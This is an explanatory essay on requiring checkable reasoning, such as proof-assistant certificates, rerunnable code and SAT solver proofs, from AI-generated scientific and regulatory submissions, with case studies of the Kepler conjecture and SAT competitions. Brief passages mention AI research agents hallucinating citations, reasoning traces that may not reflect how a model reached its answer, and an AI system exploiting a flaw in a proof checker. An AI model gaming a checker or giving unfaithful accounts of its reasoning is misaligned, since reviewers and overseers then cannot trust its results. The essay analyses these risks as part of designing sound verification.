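# Should scientific journals and regulators require checkable reasoning from AI-generated submissions?

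## What "checkable reasoning" means and why AI changes the cost of checking

Scientific journals decide what to publish, and drug regulators decide what to approve, mostly by examining documents that other people wrote. AI systems now produce some of those documents. An AI-generated submission is a paper, proof, data analysis or regulatory document whose substance comes wholly or largely from an AI system. These submissions can arrive faster than experts can review them. Journals and regulators could respond by requiring checkable reasoning, which means the steps or evidence behind a result, in a form that someone else can verify without trusting whoever produced it. Whether they should require this, or whether correct results are enough, depends a good deal on what they ask for and who pays for the checking.

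Arithmetic has a clean example. The number 2^67 − 1, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, is composite: it is a product of smaller whole numbers. Édouard Lucas proved this in 1876 without finding any factors, so anyone who doubted the result had to follow Lucas's theory and redo a long calculation. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole went to the blackboard at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287. The product was 2^67 − 1. Finding those factors had taken Cole "three years of Sundays", and checking them takes one multiplication. (A computer now does both jobs quickly, but the multiplication is still far easier than the search.)

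The pair of factors is a certificate, a piece of data submitted with an answer that lets a simple program confirm the answer. Lucas's proof is a derivation, a chain of steps from stated assumptions or data to a result. If the factors are correct, the claim is true whether they came from Cole, a lucky guess or an AI system. Most scientific claims have no such certificate. No short piece of data can confirm that a drug lowers blood pressure, so a journal or regulator has to ask for something else for such claims.

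### Five things to ask for

| Requirement | What it can show | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A derivation or certificate that a machine can check | The result follows from the stated assumptions | Whether the formal statement means what the paper says, and whether the assumptions hold |
| Code and data that others can rerun | The reported numbers come from this code and these data | Whether the data are sound and the analysis answers the question |
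| Claims traced to sources | Each number or citation leads to a real file or document | Whether the study was any good, and what the author left out |
| A provenance record | Which models, prompts, data, code and human decisions went into the result | Whether the result is right, and whether the log is complete |
| Measured performance of the tool | How often the tool is right on test cases | Whether it is right this time |

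Machine-checked derivations usually depend on a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean is the best known in AI mathematics. The author writes the theorem in Lean's language, defining every term, and supplies a proof. A small core program accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier steps. Rewriting a statement and its proof this way is called formalization. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) describes how Lean users working on long proofs first draw a graph of the lemmas, with a flag on each one that Lean has checked. Terence Tao and collaborators used such a graph to formalize a proof of the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, and contributors could work on a single lemma without keeping the whole proof in mind.

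A proof assistant checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, not whether the statement expresses the intended claim. Cole's result that 2^67 − 1 is composite should be formalized as "there exist whole numbers a and b, both greater than 1, with ab = 2^67 − 1". If the author omits "both greater than 1", then a = 1 and b = 2^67 − 1 satisfy the statement, and Lean accepts the proof even though it doesn't show that the number is composite. Somebody has to read the statement and its definitions, which is harder when an AI system has written those too.

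Rerunning code tests computational reproducibility, which means that the same code on the same data gives the same numbers. Replication is a stronger test because it tries the same claim on new data. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an experiment with autonomous research agents, shows that a paper can be reproducible and still have serious faults. A reviewer reran all five first drafts and reproduced their numbers, but asked for major revisions to four of them. The main faults were in interpretation. One draft audited labels against the same database they came from, and another led its abstract with the largest of four estimates.

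Tracing catches a different kind of fault, invented numbers and references. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), a system of 30 AI agents that writes papers, every number comes with a few lines of code that recompute it from the raw results, and every citation has to lead to an entry that the system actually fetched. These checks don't detect flaws in the experiment itself.

A provenance record is mostly useful when an editor needs to trace an error to the model, dataset or person that introduced it. Today's disclosure rules require authors to say whether and how they used AI. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) consider these rules impossible to enforce, and in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* they suggest going further, with machine-readable provenance records that ship with code others can rerun. A record may include the model's reasoning trace, the text it writes while working towards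 an answer, though that text need not reflect how the model reached the answer.

Measured performance is evidence about the tool rather than the submission. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines an AI model's credibility as trust, based on collected evidence, in its performance for a particular context of use, meaning a specific role in answering a specific question. Measuring performance may be the only practical option when a model reads images or predicts outcomes and produces no derivation to check. The evidence is statistical, and it weakens as real cases become less like the test cases.

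### Why a right answer may not be enough

Anyone can check the factors of 2^67 − 1 by multiplying them, so nobody needs to know how Cole found them. Elsewhere, editors and regulators have to decide before anyone knows whether a result is right, and the reasoning is most of the evidence they have at that point. If a drug's apparent benefit later turns out to be an error in the analysis, patients will already have taken the drug.

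A paper's main result can be correct even if the paper contains a false lemma or a bug, and anyone who reuses that lemma or code will repeat the mistake. Other researchers often want the method more than the answer, and they can reuse it only if the paper shows it. They also want to understand why a result holds, and a proof can pass Lean's checks without explaining that to a human reader.

Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, divide what a journal certifies into two parts. Technical validation is a check of whether a paper meets a stated standard of correctness or reproducibility, and editorial endorsement is a judgment of its originality and significance by people who are accountable for that judgment. Checkable reasoning helps mainly with validation, since a reproducible paper can still be not worth publishing.

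### How reviewers check now

A journal editor looks over each submission, rejects many immediately (desk rejection), and sends the rest to a few outside experts, who report on whether the work is new, important and sound. These referees are almost always unpaid, and Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, notes that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the work. Referees read the paper but seldom rerun the code or work through every line of a proof, and they miss many errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a test in which a journal gave 607 reviewers trial reports with nine major errors planted in them. The reviewers found 2.6 on average.

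Drug regulators are better equipped than journals to check submissions. The sponsor, the company or person responsible for an application, gives the FDA its trial protocols and results, usually with data on individual patients. Salaried physicians and statisticians spend months on the application and can rerun the sponsor's analyses. Inspectors can visit trial sites and factories, and sponsors' fees help fund the review. A journal can refuse a paper, but it can't inspect a laboratory and has no comparable budget, so it may have no hope of enforcing a requirement that a regulator could enforce easily.

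### Cheap generation, costly checking

Ma's argument concerns the ratio between the effort of writing a paper and the effort of checking it. Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and a lot of time, which kept many weak papers from reaching an editor. AI has removed much of that effort without making checking easier to the same degree. Referees therefore face more papers and can infer less from a paper's polish about the care behind it. The system works only while the total time needed to check all the papers stays within the hours the community has. According to *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026), if output rises k-fold and reviewer capacity stays fixed, checking per paper falls to roughly 1/k of its former level.

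*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that produced papers faster than 55 volunteers reviewed them. The system chooses machine-learning questions, runs the experiments and writes the papers without human help. It produced 166 papers in 417 hours, at about $1,120 each. The volunteers wrote 282 reviews in three weeks, and 26 of the papers still had none. The reviewers had the code, logs and raw outputs, and they flagged integrity problems, such as hallucinated citations or unverifiable results, in 39 of the 140 papers they covered. Only 16 papers had an average score that reached the acceptance threshold, so most of the reviewing effort went into work that a conference would have rejected.

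Journals are under the same pressure. Elsevier's submissions rose from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025, according to figures collected in *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026). *The Pressure Point* (Hansen, 2026) reports that submissions through ScholarOne, a widely used submission system, were 33% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025, and that editors now desk-reject 2.49 manuscripts for each one they accept, up from 1.69 in 2022. AI is only part of the cause; career pressure and years of thin investment in editorial staff and systems also contribute. NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026) reports that invitations to review have more than doubled since 2018, while the share that reviewers accept has fallen from 43% to 22%, so the number of acceptances is roughly unchanged. Some journals have run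 out of referees. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) quotes a letter rejecting an unrefereed paper because reviewing capacity had not kept pace with submissions.

Ma attributes part of the difficulty of checking reasoning to prose. An author knows which evidence supports which claim and on what assumptions, but writes a narrative that leaves this structure implicit, so every reader has to reconstruct it. Recording the structure as a graph of claims, evidence and assumptions could save readers that work. Software could then, for example, flag a claim marked as supported that has nothing supporting it. Ma concedes that the saving is still a hypothesis and that an AI system can generate a plausible graph as easily as plausible prose.

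AI could also do the checking. Ma doubts that this will be enough, partly because checking does not scale as readily as generation, but recent tests make that doubt look too pessimistic about finding errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best model caught 71 of them for about 30 cents a paper, and the weakest system caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. On physics and machine-learning papers, the strongest AI reviewers in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) caught 57 to 73% of the subtle errors. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. GPT-5.2, an older model, scored higher than the best human reviewer of each paper on a combined measure of correctness, significance and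 evidence, 60.0% to 48.2%.

Deciding which alarms are real still takes a lot of work. Litvak's best model made 512 comments on ten papers, about 51 per paper, and only about seven of those 51 matched a planted error. Nobody has established how many of the others were false alarms, since the original papers had flaws of their own. Bichler and Gopal cite a result from a journal that AI agents founded, where referees working from the text alone flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts but also 10 of 16 corrected versions. With code to run or a derivation to check, a referee could determine whether at least some of these alarms are real without arguing over the text.

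All seven errors that every system in Litvak's test missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statements about preregistration and reporting all measures, and no system flagged their absence. A journal that makes such statements required fields would notice a missing one at once, without AI.

### When a requirement pays

A requirement costs something on every submission, including the sound ones, and earns it back only on submissions with a serious error. Let p be the chance that a submission contains a serious error, d the added chance of catching it because of the requirement, L the loss if it slips through, a the author's cost of complying and r the checker's cost. The requirement pays when

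p × d × L > a + r

If p = 0.05, d = 0.4 and L = $50,000, the left side is $1,000 per submission, so the requirement is worth having if the author and checker together spend less than that on it. The three inputs are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real values for most fields.

The term d is the easiest to get wrong because it counts only the gain over existing checks. Suppose the 0.4 comes from raising the catch rate from 30% to 70%. If a journal already runs a cheap AI checker that catches 60%, the same requirement adds only 0.1, and the benefit drops to $250. L varies much more. With the same p and the original d of 0.4, a mistake that costs $5 million justifies spending up to $100,000 per submission. This is one reason a rule that is excessive for a workshop paper may be modest for a drug application.

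The effort needed to check a submission depends on the form of the evidence. It is close to zero when a program confirms a certificate, and large when a referee has to read hundreds of pages of logs. In Achim's model of peer review, editors who demand more ambitious work to keep weaker authors out also give reviewers more to verify, until the demand for reviewer time exceeds any fixed supply. Requiring longer documentation could plausibly overload reviewers in the same way unless software does most of the reading. The rule also treats an hour of an author's time as equal to an hour of a referee's, although referees' time is scarcer.

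The rule leaves out deterrence. It holds p fixed, but authors who expect a check may take more care, and some may not submit at all. That could be the larger benefit for journals facing a flood of papers that took little effort to produce, because complying restores some of the effort that used to keep weak work away. It restores very little if an AI agent can produce convincing evidence as easily as it produced the paper.

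## The Kepler conjecture: a proof that referees could not fully check

Long before AI systems wrote proofs, mathematicians had to deal with one that was too large for referees to check fully. In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that equal balls cannot fill space more densely than oranges in a grocer's pyramid, an arrangement called the face-centered cubic packing. Balls packed this way fill π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. The claim became known as the Kepler conjecture, and nobody proved it for almost four centuries. In August 1998 Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof that combined a long written argument with very large computations.

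Editors had reason to be careful with a proof of the Kepler conjecture. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2024) recalls that Wu-Yi Hsiang, a Berkeley professor, claimed a proof around 1990 and that Hales himself published counterexamples to it.

### What the computers did

A packing contains infinitely many balls, so Hales first had to reduce the claim to something finite. He divided space into cells around the balls and showed that any counterexample would contain a small cluster, one ball and its near neighbors, that violates a particular inequality. The inequality is easiest to state in the later version of the proof, where every ball has radius 1. Each neighbor gets a weight that falls linearly from 1 when it touches the central ball (centers 2 apart) to 0 when the centers are 2.52 apart. The inequality is that these weights add up to at most 12. In the orange pyramid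 each ball touches 12 others, so the sum is exactly 12.

Three bodies of computer code then showed that no cluster breaks the inequality. One listed the possible shapes of a cluster as graphs, with a point for each neighbor and lines joining points that are close together. Hales worked out properties that the graph of any counterexample must have, and a Java program searched for every graph with those properties, producing a list of 5,128.

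Another set of programs tried to rule out each graph. The distances and angles in a cluster have to satisfy many inequalities, most of them nonlinear, and the programs replaced these with linear ones. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) gives a small example, showing that no x satisfies both x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. The example replaces x² with a new variable y and keeps only the fact that y ≥ 4. Then x + y is at least 6, so it can't be at most 3. A set of linear constraints like this, usually with a quantity to minimize or maximize, is called a linear program. The original proof needed about 100,000 linear programs.

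The remaining code proved about a thousand nonlinear inequalities, in up to six variables, on which the other steps depend. It used interval arithmetic, which calculates with whole ranges of numbers, because an inequality that holds at many tested points could still fail between them. For example, interval arithmetic can show that x − arctan x is positive for every x from 1 to 2. On that range, arctan x lies between 0.78 and 1.11, so the difference must lie between −0.11 and 1.22, which doesn't rule out a negative value. Halving the range gives tighter bounds. From 1 to 1.5, arctan x is at most 0.983, so the difference is at least 0.017. From 1.5 to 2, the difference is at least 0.39, so it is positive over the whole range. With six variables, halving every range once gives 64 combinations of ranges to check, and halving again gives 4,096. Hales and Ferguson used sharper estimates to reduce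 the number, but the calculation was still far too long to do by hand.

### What the referees could certify

The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal, had asked Hales for the paper. It arrived as 250 pages of argument with more than 3 gigabytes of code and data, and the editors assigned twelve referees. Robert MacPherson, an *Annals* editor, said they had hoped to build confidence in computer-assisted proofs by verifying this one completely. "We failed," he said, as Rachel Thomas (2004) reports in *Welcome to the maths lab*. After four years the chief referee, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that he was 99% certain the proof was correct, but that the panel could not certify all of it, although every part they had examined held up.

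Hales, Harrison and colleagues (2009) explain in *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* why the code was so hard to check. Hales's code had more than 50,000 lines in several languages, and Ferguson's had 137,000 lines of C, many of them copies of one another. By comparison, a well-known computer proof of the four-color theorem, which is about coloring maps, has fewer than 3,000 lines. The authors had run many separate programs thousands of times over four years, and some of the calculations were later difficult to find in the source code.

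Even reading every line of the code might not have been enough to check it. A computer rounds most decimals, so interval arithmetic is only safe if the program rounds the bottom of each range down and the top up. The original code did this by switching the processor's rounding mode in at least 400 places, and each switch stayed in effect until the next. To confirm one line, a referee had to know which mode the processor was in when it reached that line.

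The way the manuscript was written made the proof harder to check. MacPherson wrote to Hales that the referees had run out of energy, and wondered whether a clearer text would have let them finish. The case therefore shows only that twelve experts couldn't check this computation as written, not that they could never have checked one of its size.

The *Annals* published a shortened version of the written part in 2005 as Hales's 121-page *A proof of the Kepler conjecture*. *Discrete and Computational Geometry*, a more specialized journal, published the full proof in 2006, nearly eight years after submission. Its editors wrote in a foreword that the reviewers were strongly convinced of the proof's "essential correctness", and that its nature made it hard for people to check every step reliably.

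The experience changed the rules at the *Annals*, whose editors had previously expected referees to check the computer part of a proof thoroughly. Under the new policy, referees still check the human part for correctness, but the computer part "may not be checked line-by-line". Referees look instead at how the authors guarded against error, using interval arithmetic for rounding, readable code and consistency checks for bugs, and repeated calculations for machine faults. Authors must also supply the code, its documentation and its output for the journal's website, so that others can inspect the code and rerun it. The editors want code that an interested person can readily check, and Hales's own code probably would not have met that standard.

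That statement was still on the Annals of Mathematics' *Editorial Board* page in 2026, where it applies to "exceptionally important" theorems. The journal's current *Submission Guidelines* add a declaration of AI use and make human authors fully responsible for correctness, but they don't call for a machine-checked proof. Two mathematical societies have similar policies. The American Mathematical Society's *Guidelines for the Submission, Refereeing and Publication of Computer-Assisted Proofs* (2017) call for enough detail for experts to validate a proof and recommend access to the software. The London Mathematical Society's *Computer Aided Proofs* (2024) requires authors to deposit commented code.

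### Flyspeck: replacing the referees with a proof assistant

Hales wasn't satisfied with the referees' 99% certainty, so in January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to formalize the whole proof, both text and computations. The team used two proof assistants, HOL Light for most of the work and Isabelle for the list of graphs. HOL Light's core program is only a few hundred lines long, with three axioms and ten basic rules.

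The collaborators finished in 2014, and *Forum of Mathematics, Pi* published their 22-author account in 2017. Hales estimates that the project took about 20 work-years and produced half a million lines. A laptop can check the main part in about five hours. The graphs and the linear programs each take less than a day, and the nonlinear inequalities take about 5,000 processor-hours. Outsiders could repeat these checks without understanding the geometry, and both Josef Urban, a specialist in automated reasoning, and an anonymous referee did so.

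Certificates allowed the linear programs to be checked with little computation. In the small example above, the constraints are x + y ≤ 3, −x ≤ −2 and −y ≤ −4. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3, which is false, so they can't all hold. In harder cases, each constraint must be multiplied by a suitable number before the addition. Ordinary software, which nobody had to trust, searched for these multipliers, and HOL Light only did the arithmetic. It confirmed all 43,078 linear programs in the new version of the proof in about 15 hours.

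The Flyspeck team verified a new proof, not the one the referees had read. They wrote it alongside the formal version, using different inequalities and a simpler way of dividing space that Christian Marchal had introduced in 2007. Hales and colleagues therefore don't claim that the original text or code is free of errors. They corrected hundreds of small errors along the way and found a more serious one. At a difficult point in the written argument, Hales had assumed, without fully justifying it, that certain regions could be treated as simple polygons. The 2009 revision supplies the missing argument.

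The most significant error was in the written mathematics, although the referees had been unable to fully check the code. The authors found the error while preparing a more detailed text for formalization, which suggests that part of the benefit came from having to spell everything out. The formal work also exposed a bug in the Java program that listed the graphs. The original calculation had never triggered the bug, so no graphs were missing from the list. The list was longer than necessary, since 2,771 graphs would have been enough.

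None of these errors made the theorem false. The referees' 99% confidence turned out to be justified, which makes Flyspeck harder to defend as a way of catching mistakes. Suppose a year of expert work costs $100,000, so that the project cost $2 million, and suppose the remaining chance of a fatal error was 1%. Even if formalization were certain to catch such an error, it would be worth the $2 million only if publishing a false proof did more than $200 million of damage. A false theorem about stacking balls is very unlikely to do that much damage. The project also produced a large library of formal geometry and analysis and a tool that others can use to prove inequalities.

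People still had something to check, starting with the statement of the theorem. For every packing of balls of radius 1, it gives a constant c such that the number of centers within distance r of a fixed point, for any r ≥ 1, is at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

Dividing by r³ turns the count into a density of at most π/√18 + c/r, and the second term vanishes as r grows. The team chose this form partly because it avoids the formal theory of volume, which leaves fewer definitions for a reader to examine. The weakest point was the theorem about graphs. Someone had translated it by hand from Isabelle into HOL Light, which took the translation as an assumption. Mark Adams, who worked on auditing the proof, advised auditors to assume malicious intent instead of arguing that an innocent mistake is unlikely. His advice seems right for an AI-generated proof too, since an AI system may find a flaw in the checker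 that no honest author would use.

### A journal that requires machine checking

Since 1990, the journal Formalized Mathematics, from the University of Białystok in Poland, has required articles to be checked by Mizar, a proof assistant whose language resembles ordinary mathematical English. Authors run the Mizar verifier on their file until it finds no more errors. Under the journal's *Instruction for authors*, they then submit the file to the Mizar Mathematical Library, with a summary and introduction in normal prose. Software translates the formal text into English for publication.

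Mizar's *How to submit an article to the MML* also asks authors to run programs that look for flaws such as unnecessary references. Files that don't meet the criteria go back without review, and a committee reads the rest. This order suits a shortage of referees, because they don't spend time finding steps that don't follow from the ones before.

The journal Formalized Mathematics published only 20 articles in 2025, many of them on established results such as Stirling's formula and the basics of Galois theory. The library behind it is much larger. Naumowicz (2025), in *Mizar*, counts 1,498 articles by more than 270 authors, with over 73,000 theorems. A typical submission is about 1,700 lines long, so Flyspeck was the size of roughly 300 articles, or 15 years of the journal's output at its 2025 rate, though lines in different proof languages are only loosely comparable.

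The journal best equipped to accept AI-generated proofs doesn't seem to want them. Its *Publication Ethics and Publication Malpractice Statement* allows authors to use generative AI in writing only to improve language and readability. Mizar would check an AI system's proof exactly as it checks a person's, so the restriction must have a purpose other than ensuring logical correctness, perhaps keeping a human author responsible for the work.

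General journals had practical reasons not to follow. Emily Riehl, in *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, estimates that most mathematics departments have few if any people who actively work with proof assistants, and says that even early adopters find them too hard for most everyday proof writing. A general journal that required them would have turned away nearly all its authors. The work required also varies by field, because every concept in a formal proof needs its own library of basic lemmas. A paper in a well-covered field can build on existing libraries, while one in a new field may have to formalize years of background first. Some mathematicians also worry that a shift to formal proof would reduce human understanding, which Riehl calls "the real point of what we do".

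AI has weakened the objection about labor. Flyspeck took 11 years, whereas OpenAI put one of the proofs in its October 2026 mathematics release into Lean the day after finding it. Twenty work-years is therefore a poor estimate of the labor a machine-checking rule would now require from an author with access to such a system. Somebody would still have to read the formal statement, though, and journals are already short of referees who could do this.

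## SAT competitions: a rule that solvers must submit checkable proofs

Computer scientists already require checkable proofs from some programs whose answers nobody can check by hand. A SAT (satisfiability) solver decides whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Chip designers use solvers to look for faults, and mathematicians use them on problems that can be reduced to an enormous but finite number of cases. Developers enter their solvers in a regular competition. For years its organizers accepted the answer "no", meaning that no such choice exists, without a proof. They now require a proof with every "no" in the Main track, their principal contest.

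### Why a "no" needs a proof

A solver reads the formula as a list of clauses. Each clause is a set of alternatives joined by "or", and all the clauses must hold at once. If the answer is yes, the solver prints the values it found, and anyone can check that they satisfy every clause. The values are a certificate, like Cole's factors. A "no" is harder to support because it means every assignment of values fails. A formula with 1,000 variables has 2^1000 assignments, a number with 302 digits.

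The following formula has only two variables, but the same kind of reasoning works on large ones:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

Suppose a is false. Clause 1 then forces b to be true and clause 2 forces it to be false, which is a conflict. So a has to be true in any solution, and the solver may add "a" to the list as clause 5. With a true, clause 3 forces b to be true and clause 4 forces it to be false. This conflict doesn't depend on any assumption, so the formula has no solution.

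The proof file needs only two lines, the clause "a" and then the empty clause, which contains no alternatives and so can never be true. For each line, the checker assumes that the new clause is false, works out which values this forces, and accepts the line if it reaches a conflict. The checker does not search for useful clauses, because the solver has already found them.

Pollitt (2023), in *Efficient Proof Checking*, gives the same example in DRAT, the standard format. The DRAT version also deletes clauses 1 and 2 after adding "a", since both then hold automatically. In a long proof, deletions like these save the checker a lot of work. DRAT also allows clauses that don't follow from the formula, provided that adding them can't turn a formula with a solution into one without. This lets a solver introduce abbreviations, such as a new variable x that stands for "a and b".

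A DRAT checker has to find each conflict itself. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) introduced the LRAT format, which adds hints that list the clauses to use, in order. In the example, the hint for "a" is 1, 2 and the hint for the empty clause is 5, 3, 4. Following hints is so simple that researchers have written LRAT checkers and formally proved that the checkers never accept a "no" for a formula that has a solution.

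The 2020 competition used two proof checkers, as Froleyks, Heule and colleagues (2021) describe in *SAT Competition 2020*. DRAT-trim, which is fast but unverified, checked each proof and converted it to the LRAT format. cake_lpr, which is verified, then checked the converted proof. cake_lpr sometimes ran out of resources, but it never rejected a proof that DRAT-trim had accepted.

### From an optional track to a condition of entry

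Without proofs, organizers can check a solver's "no", meaning that a formula has no solution, only against other solvers' answers. Under the *Rules of the 2011 SAT Competition* (Järvisalo, Le Berre and Roussel, 2011), a solver could be disqualified for a wrong "no" only if someone already knew that the formula had a solution. Otherwise, the mistake would have gone unnoticed. A related contest still had this problem in 2026. Its results page, PB Competition's *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026), warns that an "UNSATISFIABLE answer is not reliable".

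Bugs in SAT solvers "routinely occur", according to *Frying the Egg Roasting the Chicken* (2020). Gocht and Nordström (2022), in *Certifying Parity Reasoning Efficiently Using Pseudo-Boolean Proofs*, add that ordinary testing has done little to solve the problem and that modern solvers are too complex to verify formally. Checking a proof of each answer avoids both difficulties. The solver may still have bugs, but they can't get a false claim that no solution exists past the checker.

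The organizers phased the rule in. In 2011, proofs were optional, and solvers that produced them ran in an experimental track with no prizes or official ranking. The SAT Competition (2013) made proofs compulsory in its sequential tracks for unsatisfiable formulas (those with no solution). By 2016, the Main track counted an "unsatisfiable" answer only if the solver supplied a valid DRAT proof (Balyo, Heule and Jarvisalo, 2017, *SAT Competition 2016*).

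Most solver authors could comply easily, because a typical solver already derives new clauses as it works and only has to print them. According to the SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2013), this typically took ten lines of code. The organizers also accepted resolution proofs, which spell out how each new clause comes from earlier ones. These are quick to check, but they can be huge and are hard for a solver to produce. According to the SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2020), the organizers dropped them because no recent participant had shown any interest. That left the lists of clauses, which are easier for authors to produce but take more work to check.

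In 2020 a solver had 5,000 seconds for each formula, and the checker had 45,000 seconds for each proof. If the checker ran out of time, the formula counted as unsolved, even if the answer was right. The organizers moved four of the 64 entries out of the Main track for invalid proofs, and disqualified six more for "yes" answers whose values didn't satisfy the formula. Under the SAT Competition's current *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, an incorrect proof leads to disqualification.

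Froleyks and colleagues say the organizers demoted solvers whose result was correct but whose certificate was wrong, so the four invalid proofs don't show that four solvers gave wrong answers. Froleyks and colleagues list no Main-track disqualification that year for wrongly reporting that a formula had no solution, so the rule may have directly caught few wrong answers.

Some of the benefit probably comes before the competition, while developers are still testing their solvers. Pollitt, Fleury and Biere (*Faster LRAT Checking Than Solving with CaDiCaL*, 2023) built a proof checker into CaDiCaL, a leading solver, and ran the combination on automatically generated tests, which made bugs much easier to find and fix.

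### What the proofs cost

Writing a proof adds little to a good solver's running time. On unsatisfiable formulas from the 2022 competition, CaDiCaL slowed down by about 5% when it wrote LRAT proofs directly. Writing and checking the proofs added 30% to the solving time in total, whereas the competition's procedure added 180%.

Other estimates also suggest that checking now takes less time relative to solving. *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication* (2021) put DRAT checking at about twice the solving time. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) put checking at roughly the same time as solving, and LRAT checking at much less. The ranking counts only the solver's time, so the organizers supply the computer time for checking, which is far easier to obtain than expert referees' time.

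Storage is harder to manage. A few proofs in 2014 exceeded the 100-gigabyte limit. Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2026) say in *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* that the largest proofs are now approaching a terabyte. In 2025 the competition moved to machines with less memory, and some checks of large proofs crashed.

One way around this is to check the proof as the solver produces it, without storing it. *Happy Ending* (2024) used a solver to show that any 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, include the corners of a convex hexagon with no other point inside. The solver sent each proof step to a verified checker running alongside it, which added little to the running time.

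Proofs can take much more computing time for harder kinds of problem. In MaxSAT, the solver looks for the best assignment when none can satisfy every clause. In *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving* (2025), writing proofs slowed a MaxSAT solver by a median of 19%, but on a tenth of the problems the solver took more than 4.6 times as long. Checking the proofs took a median of 43 times as long as solving. The researchers consider this too slow for practical use, but they hadn't yet tried to optimize the checking.

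Solvers that run on many processors at once are also difficult to check, because the processors share clauses as they work. The organizers have never extended the rule to the Parallel track, and in 2020 they knew of no efficient way to do it. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), from a research group in Karlsruhe, describes a new format that lets many processors write and check a proof together. The group also entered a parallel solver that checked its proofs in real time. This entry did significantly worse than the group's winning entry, but the two used different underlying solvers, so checking may explain only part of the gap.

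### A 200-terabyte proof

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem shows how large a checkable proof can get. The question is whether someone can divide the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on into two groups so that neither contains a triple with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that such a division exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825.

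They gave each number a variable that is true if the number goes in the first group. The triple 3, 4, 5 becomes two clauses, "x3 or x4 or x5" and "not x3 or not x4 or not x5", which prevent all three numbers from being in the same group. Anyone can check a valid division of the numbers up to 7,824 in about a second. To show that no valid division exists for the numbers up to 7,825, the researchers split the problem into a million cases and ran 800 processor cores for about two days, or 35,000 CPU hours.

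The resulting DRAT proof was almost 200 terabytes, and checking it took about 16,000 CPU hours. It was still 14 terabytes after compression, so the researchers published a 68-gigabyte file that records how they split the cases. Anyone can use this file to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 CPU hours and then check it. At an assumed price of 5 cents per CPU hour, regenerating and checking the proof would cost about $1,450.

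*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a stricter test, in which researchers regenerated the proof and ran it through a formally verified checker. In the more detailed format this checker needed, the proof took up 389 terabytes, and the verified check alone took 2,608 CPU days. The result still depends on whether the formula correctly expresses the original problem. Heule and colleagues generated the formula with 19 lines of code, which a person can read in a few minutes.

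This proof is tens of thousands of times larger than the Kepler files, so size was not what kept the referees from checking Hales's computation. They had to judge whether a large body of code was correct, whereas a DRAT checker can confirm each step of a solver's output without examining the solver's code.

The proof gives a reader very little understanding, and Heule and colleagues call such proofs "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view. They did find a partial explanation for why no valid division includes 7,825. Every valid division of the numbers up to 7,824 puts 5,180 and 5,865 in one group and 625 and 7,800 in the other, though only the computation shows this. Since 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², the number 7,825 can't go in either group.

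### Techniques that the format kept out

The rule also kept some good solvers out of the Main track. Many problems contain symmetries, and a solver can save time by searching only one of two mirror-image cases. In the triples problem, swapping the two groups turns any valid division into another one, so the solver can put the number 2,520 in the first group. This step doesn't follow from the formula, since it discards half of the solutions. It is safe because if any solution exists, one with 2,520 in the first group does too.

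DRAT can justify breaking one symmetry like this. However, *Faster Certified Symmetry Breaking Using Orders With Auxiliary Variables* (Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2025) reports that nobody knows a general way to justify breaking more than one in DRAT, or whether one exists. In 2016 the symmetry-breaking solver BreakIDCOMiniSatPS couldn't write proofs, so it could compete only in the No-Limits track, which accepted a "no" without a proof. It won, solving 178 formulas to the runner-up's 162. Balyo and colleagues considered symmetry breaking expressible in DRAT, but Anders and colleagues say that researchers knew how to express it only in special cases.

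Parity reasoning had a similar problem. Suppose exactly one of x and y is true, exactly one of y and z, and exactly one of x and z. Writing true as 1 and false as 0 gives x + y = 1, y + z = 1 and x + z = 1. Adding the equations gives 2(x + y + z) = 3, which is impossible for whole numbers. DRAT works with clauses instead of equations. It can express such arguments in principle, but the proofs for large problems become too long to be practical. Gocht and Nordström used inequalities between whole numbers, which reduced proof size and checking time by orders of magnitude.

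Gocht, Nordström and two colleagues later extended this approach to symmetries in general, but their method treated an assignment of n variables as an n-digit binary number. With 1,000 variables, the checker had to handle numbers of about 300 decimal digits. Anders and colleagues replaced these large numbers with extra variables that compare two assignments one digit at a time. On competition formulas, their method let the VeriPB checker finish 95 proofs that had exceeded its limits under the old method, while eight proofs finished only under the old method.

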